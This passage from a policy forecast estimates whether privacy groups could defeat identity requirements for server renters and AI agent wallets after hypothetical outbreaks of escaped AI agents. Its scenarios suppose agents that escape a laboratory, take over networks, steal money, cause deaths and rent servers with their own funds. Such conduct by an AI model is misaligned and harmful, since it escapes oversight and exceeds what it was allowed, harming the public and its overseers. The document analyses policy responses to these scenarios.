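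Civil-liberties groups would also ask Congress to make officials get a warrant for a cloud company's customer records, since the Constitution probably does not require one. The law would need an emergency exception, because AI agents can take over a network in hours. Federal law already lets providers volunteer customer records when they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. That exception might not cover an outbreak in which AIs only stole money, so lawmakers would have to decide how much wider to make it.

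Opponents could more easily win expiry dates, which would give them another vote after the fear had faded. Congress put expiry dates on several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers, then renewed most of them. One that allowed the collection of business records lapsed in 2020. Congress set no expiry date for the requirement that banks identify their customers.

Privacy-preserving credentials would appeal most to Coinbase and parts of the cryptocurrency industry. The EFF would be skeptical because the checks might spread, and investigators would object if nobody could recover the holder's name. The most plausible compromise is a credential that a court could order a trustee to decrypt, but it probably could not be ready within a year of an outbreak.

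### Chances of success by route

The estimates below are for a rule that requires everyone who rents a server to identify themselves. Opponents succeed if, two years after officials or lawmakers propose the rule, most customers can still rent a server without proving who they are. For an emergency order or a statute, the two years begin when it takes effect. The outcome counts as a success even if the opponents did not cause it. Each estimate assumes that the government has chosen the route it covers.

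| Route | Contained incidents | Large losses, no deaths | Many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency rule after public comment | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| Emergency order | 70% | 45% | 20% |
| Bill that Congress has not yet passed | 95% | 50% | 15% |
| Clear statute, challenged in court | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Opponents would have the most opportunities to challenge an agency rule. The Commerce Department took three years to propose its cloud rule, so officials could easily miss a two-year deadline. The 1977 emergency powers law covers transactions with a foreign interest, and no other statute clearly lets an agency identify every American who rents a server. But officials would work faster after an outbreak, and a judge might accept that they had to check everyone to find the foreigners. If many people had died, agencies would also have public support and a better argument for skipping the public comment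 stage.

An emergency order could take effect within days, and millions of people might hand over their documents before a court heard the case. But the 1977 law also requires that the threat come at least substantially from outside the United States. A program that escaped from a laboratory in California and belongs to nobody would fit this requirement poorly. At the middle level, a court would have time to consider this question, and opponents would have a reasonable chance of winning. After many deaths, most judges would be reluctant to stop the order while copies of the program were still running.

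FinCEN has an emergency tool for payments, the geographic targeting order, which can require businesses in a particular area to keep extra records and file extra reports for up to 180 days at a time. BDO (2026) lists one for the southwest border that was due to expire on September 2, 2026, unless FinCEN renewed it. An earlier border order required reports on cash transactions of more than $200, and in 2025 federal judges in Texas and California temporarily blocked it for businesses that had sued. FinCEN might try a similar order for agent wallets, but limiting it to one area would make little sense for software, and it would not reach cloud companies.

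In Congress, the opponents' chances depend heavily on the scale of the outbreak. Most bills fail anyway, and after contained incidents lawmakers would probably continue to focus on developers. After a mid-sized outbreak, large cloud companies would lobby for a threshold, and they might win one that exempts small customers from identity checks. But few members seemed to see privacy as an issue when the House voted on remote access to chips. After many deaths, Congress could act as fast as it did in 2001, because members would not want to explain a vote against the bill.

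Once a statute had passed, opponents would find it very hard to defeat in court. *Miller* and *Paxton* would help the government, and even a successful challenge might only win an exemption for anonymous publishers or threatened groups.

Opponents would do better against a ban on self-hosted agent wallets. They might have a 25% chance of defeating it in court at the middle level, because a ban on publishing software raises a stronger free-speech claim than an identity check does. They would have almost no chance against an identity rule for hosted wallets, which most of the industry could accept.

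If a middle-level outbreak happened, the United States would probably require identification for hosted agent wallets within two years (60%) and for customers above some threshold of computing power or spending (55%). A requirement for everyone who rents a server is less likely (25%), and a ban on self-hosted agent wallets is unlikely (10%).

### Why a clear statute would undo the mixer victory

The 1977 law lets the president block "property", and the users in *Van Loon* won because the judges decided that a program nobody can control can't be owned and so isn't property. Congress could remove that ground by adding one sentence to the law, such as "Property includes any smart contract, whether or not a person can own or alter it." A court would then apply that definition instead of looking for the word's ordinary meaning.

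Similarly, if Congress required every server provider to verify every customer's identity, opponents could no longer argue, as they did in 2024, that a law about foreign interests does not cover deals between Americans. Even after *Loper Bright*, judges have to follow a clear law. Opponents would have only constitutional claims left, and the *Van Loon* plaintiffs lost theirs in the trial court.

A clear statute can still fail if the executive branch does not want to enforce it. The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report their real owners to FinCEN. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026), FinCEN ended this requirement for American companies through an interim rule in March 2025 and a final rule in August 2026. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October, arguing that the agency had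 rewritten the law. Opponents of a server law could therefore win by persuading a friendly administration, as small-business groups and others did here, but they would have to wait until the outbreak no longer seemed urgent.

### How the forecast could be wrong

The opponents could do much better than these estimates if the agents had stolen all the computers they ran on. There is some evidence that fear of terrorism raises support for a security measure only among people who think the measure works. A few weeks of hearings about hacked machines might convince the public that passport checks were irrelevant and that companies needed better security. By then, AI agents might also be renting a large share of servers for legitimate businesses. Thousands of companies would tell Congress that a manual identity check would interrupt their work, and their lobbying could matter more than the EFF's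 arguments about privacy.

Courts could also unexpectedly rule against a universal identity check. Congress has never required people to show identification before publishing, and many people cannot run an independent website without renting a server. A judge who saw renting a server as comparable to publishing could treat the check as a license to speak. The Supreme Court made an exception to the third-party doctrine for phone location records in 2018, and it could make another.

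The forecast may underestimate how quickly companies could start requiring identification without any law. Since 2025, OpenAI has required some business customers to verify their identity with a government document before using certain advanced models. After an outbreak, insurers and investors could push cloud companies to do the same within weeks. No agency would take public comments, and the First and Fourth Amendments would not apply to the companies' own decisions. By the time Congress debated a bill, most customers might already have shown identification, and the law would only make the practice permanent.

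Opponents might also be weaker than their record suggests. The proposals on wallets, mixers and cloud customers all stalled for years, which is less likely when the public wants action. Trade groups also did much of the work against the cloud rule. If they settled early, the privacy organizations would have to run their own campaign on a subject where they have little experience. The survey results on identification cards suggest they could not count on public opinion returning to their side.

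### Early signs to watch

Some of the evidence could arrive before any large outbreak:

- **A rented server.** If investigators confirmed that an escaped agent had rented a computer with its own money, supporters of identity checks would have the example they lacked in 2026.
- **The stablecoin rule.** BDO expects the final anti-money-laundering and sanctions rule for stablecoin issuers to take effect by January 18, 2027. Any mention of AI agents would show how FinCEN plans to treat their wallets.
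- **Comments on rented chips.** If the EFF or the ACLU commented on the Commerce Department's November rule before the January deadline, it would suggest that they now see cloud customers' privacy as their issue.
- **Voluntary checks.** If a large cloud company began to require documents for small accounts, the chance of a universal requirement would rise well above 25%.
- **Better polling.** A survey that asked directly about identification for server customers, and repeated the question after the next incident, would be more useful than any of the comparisons with terrorism.
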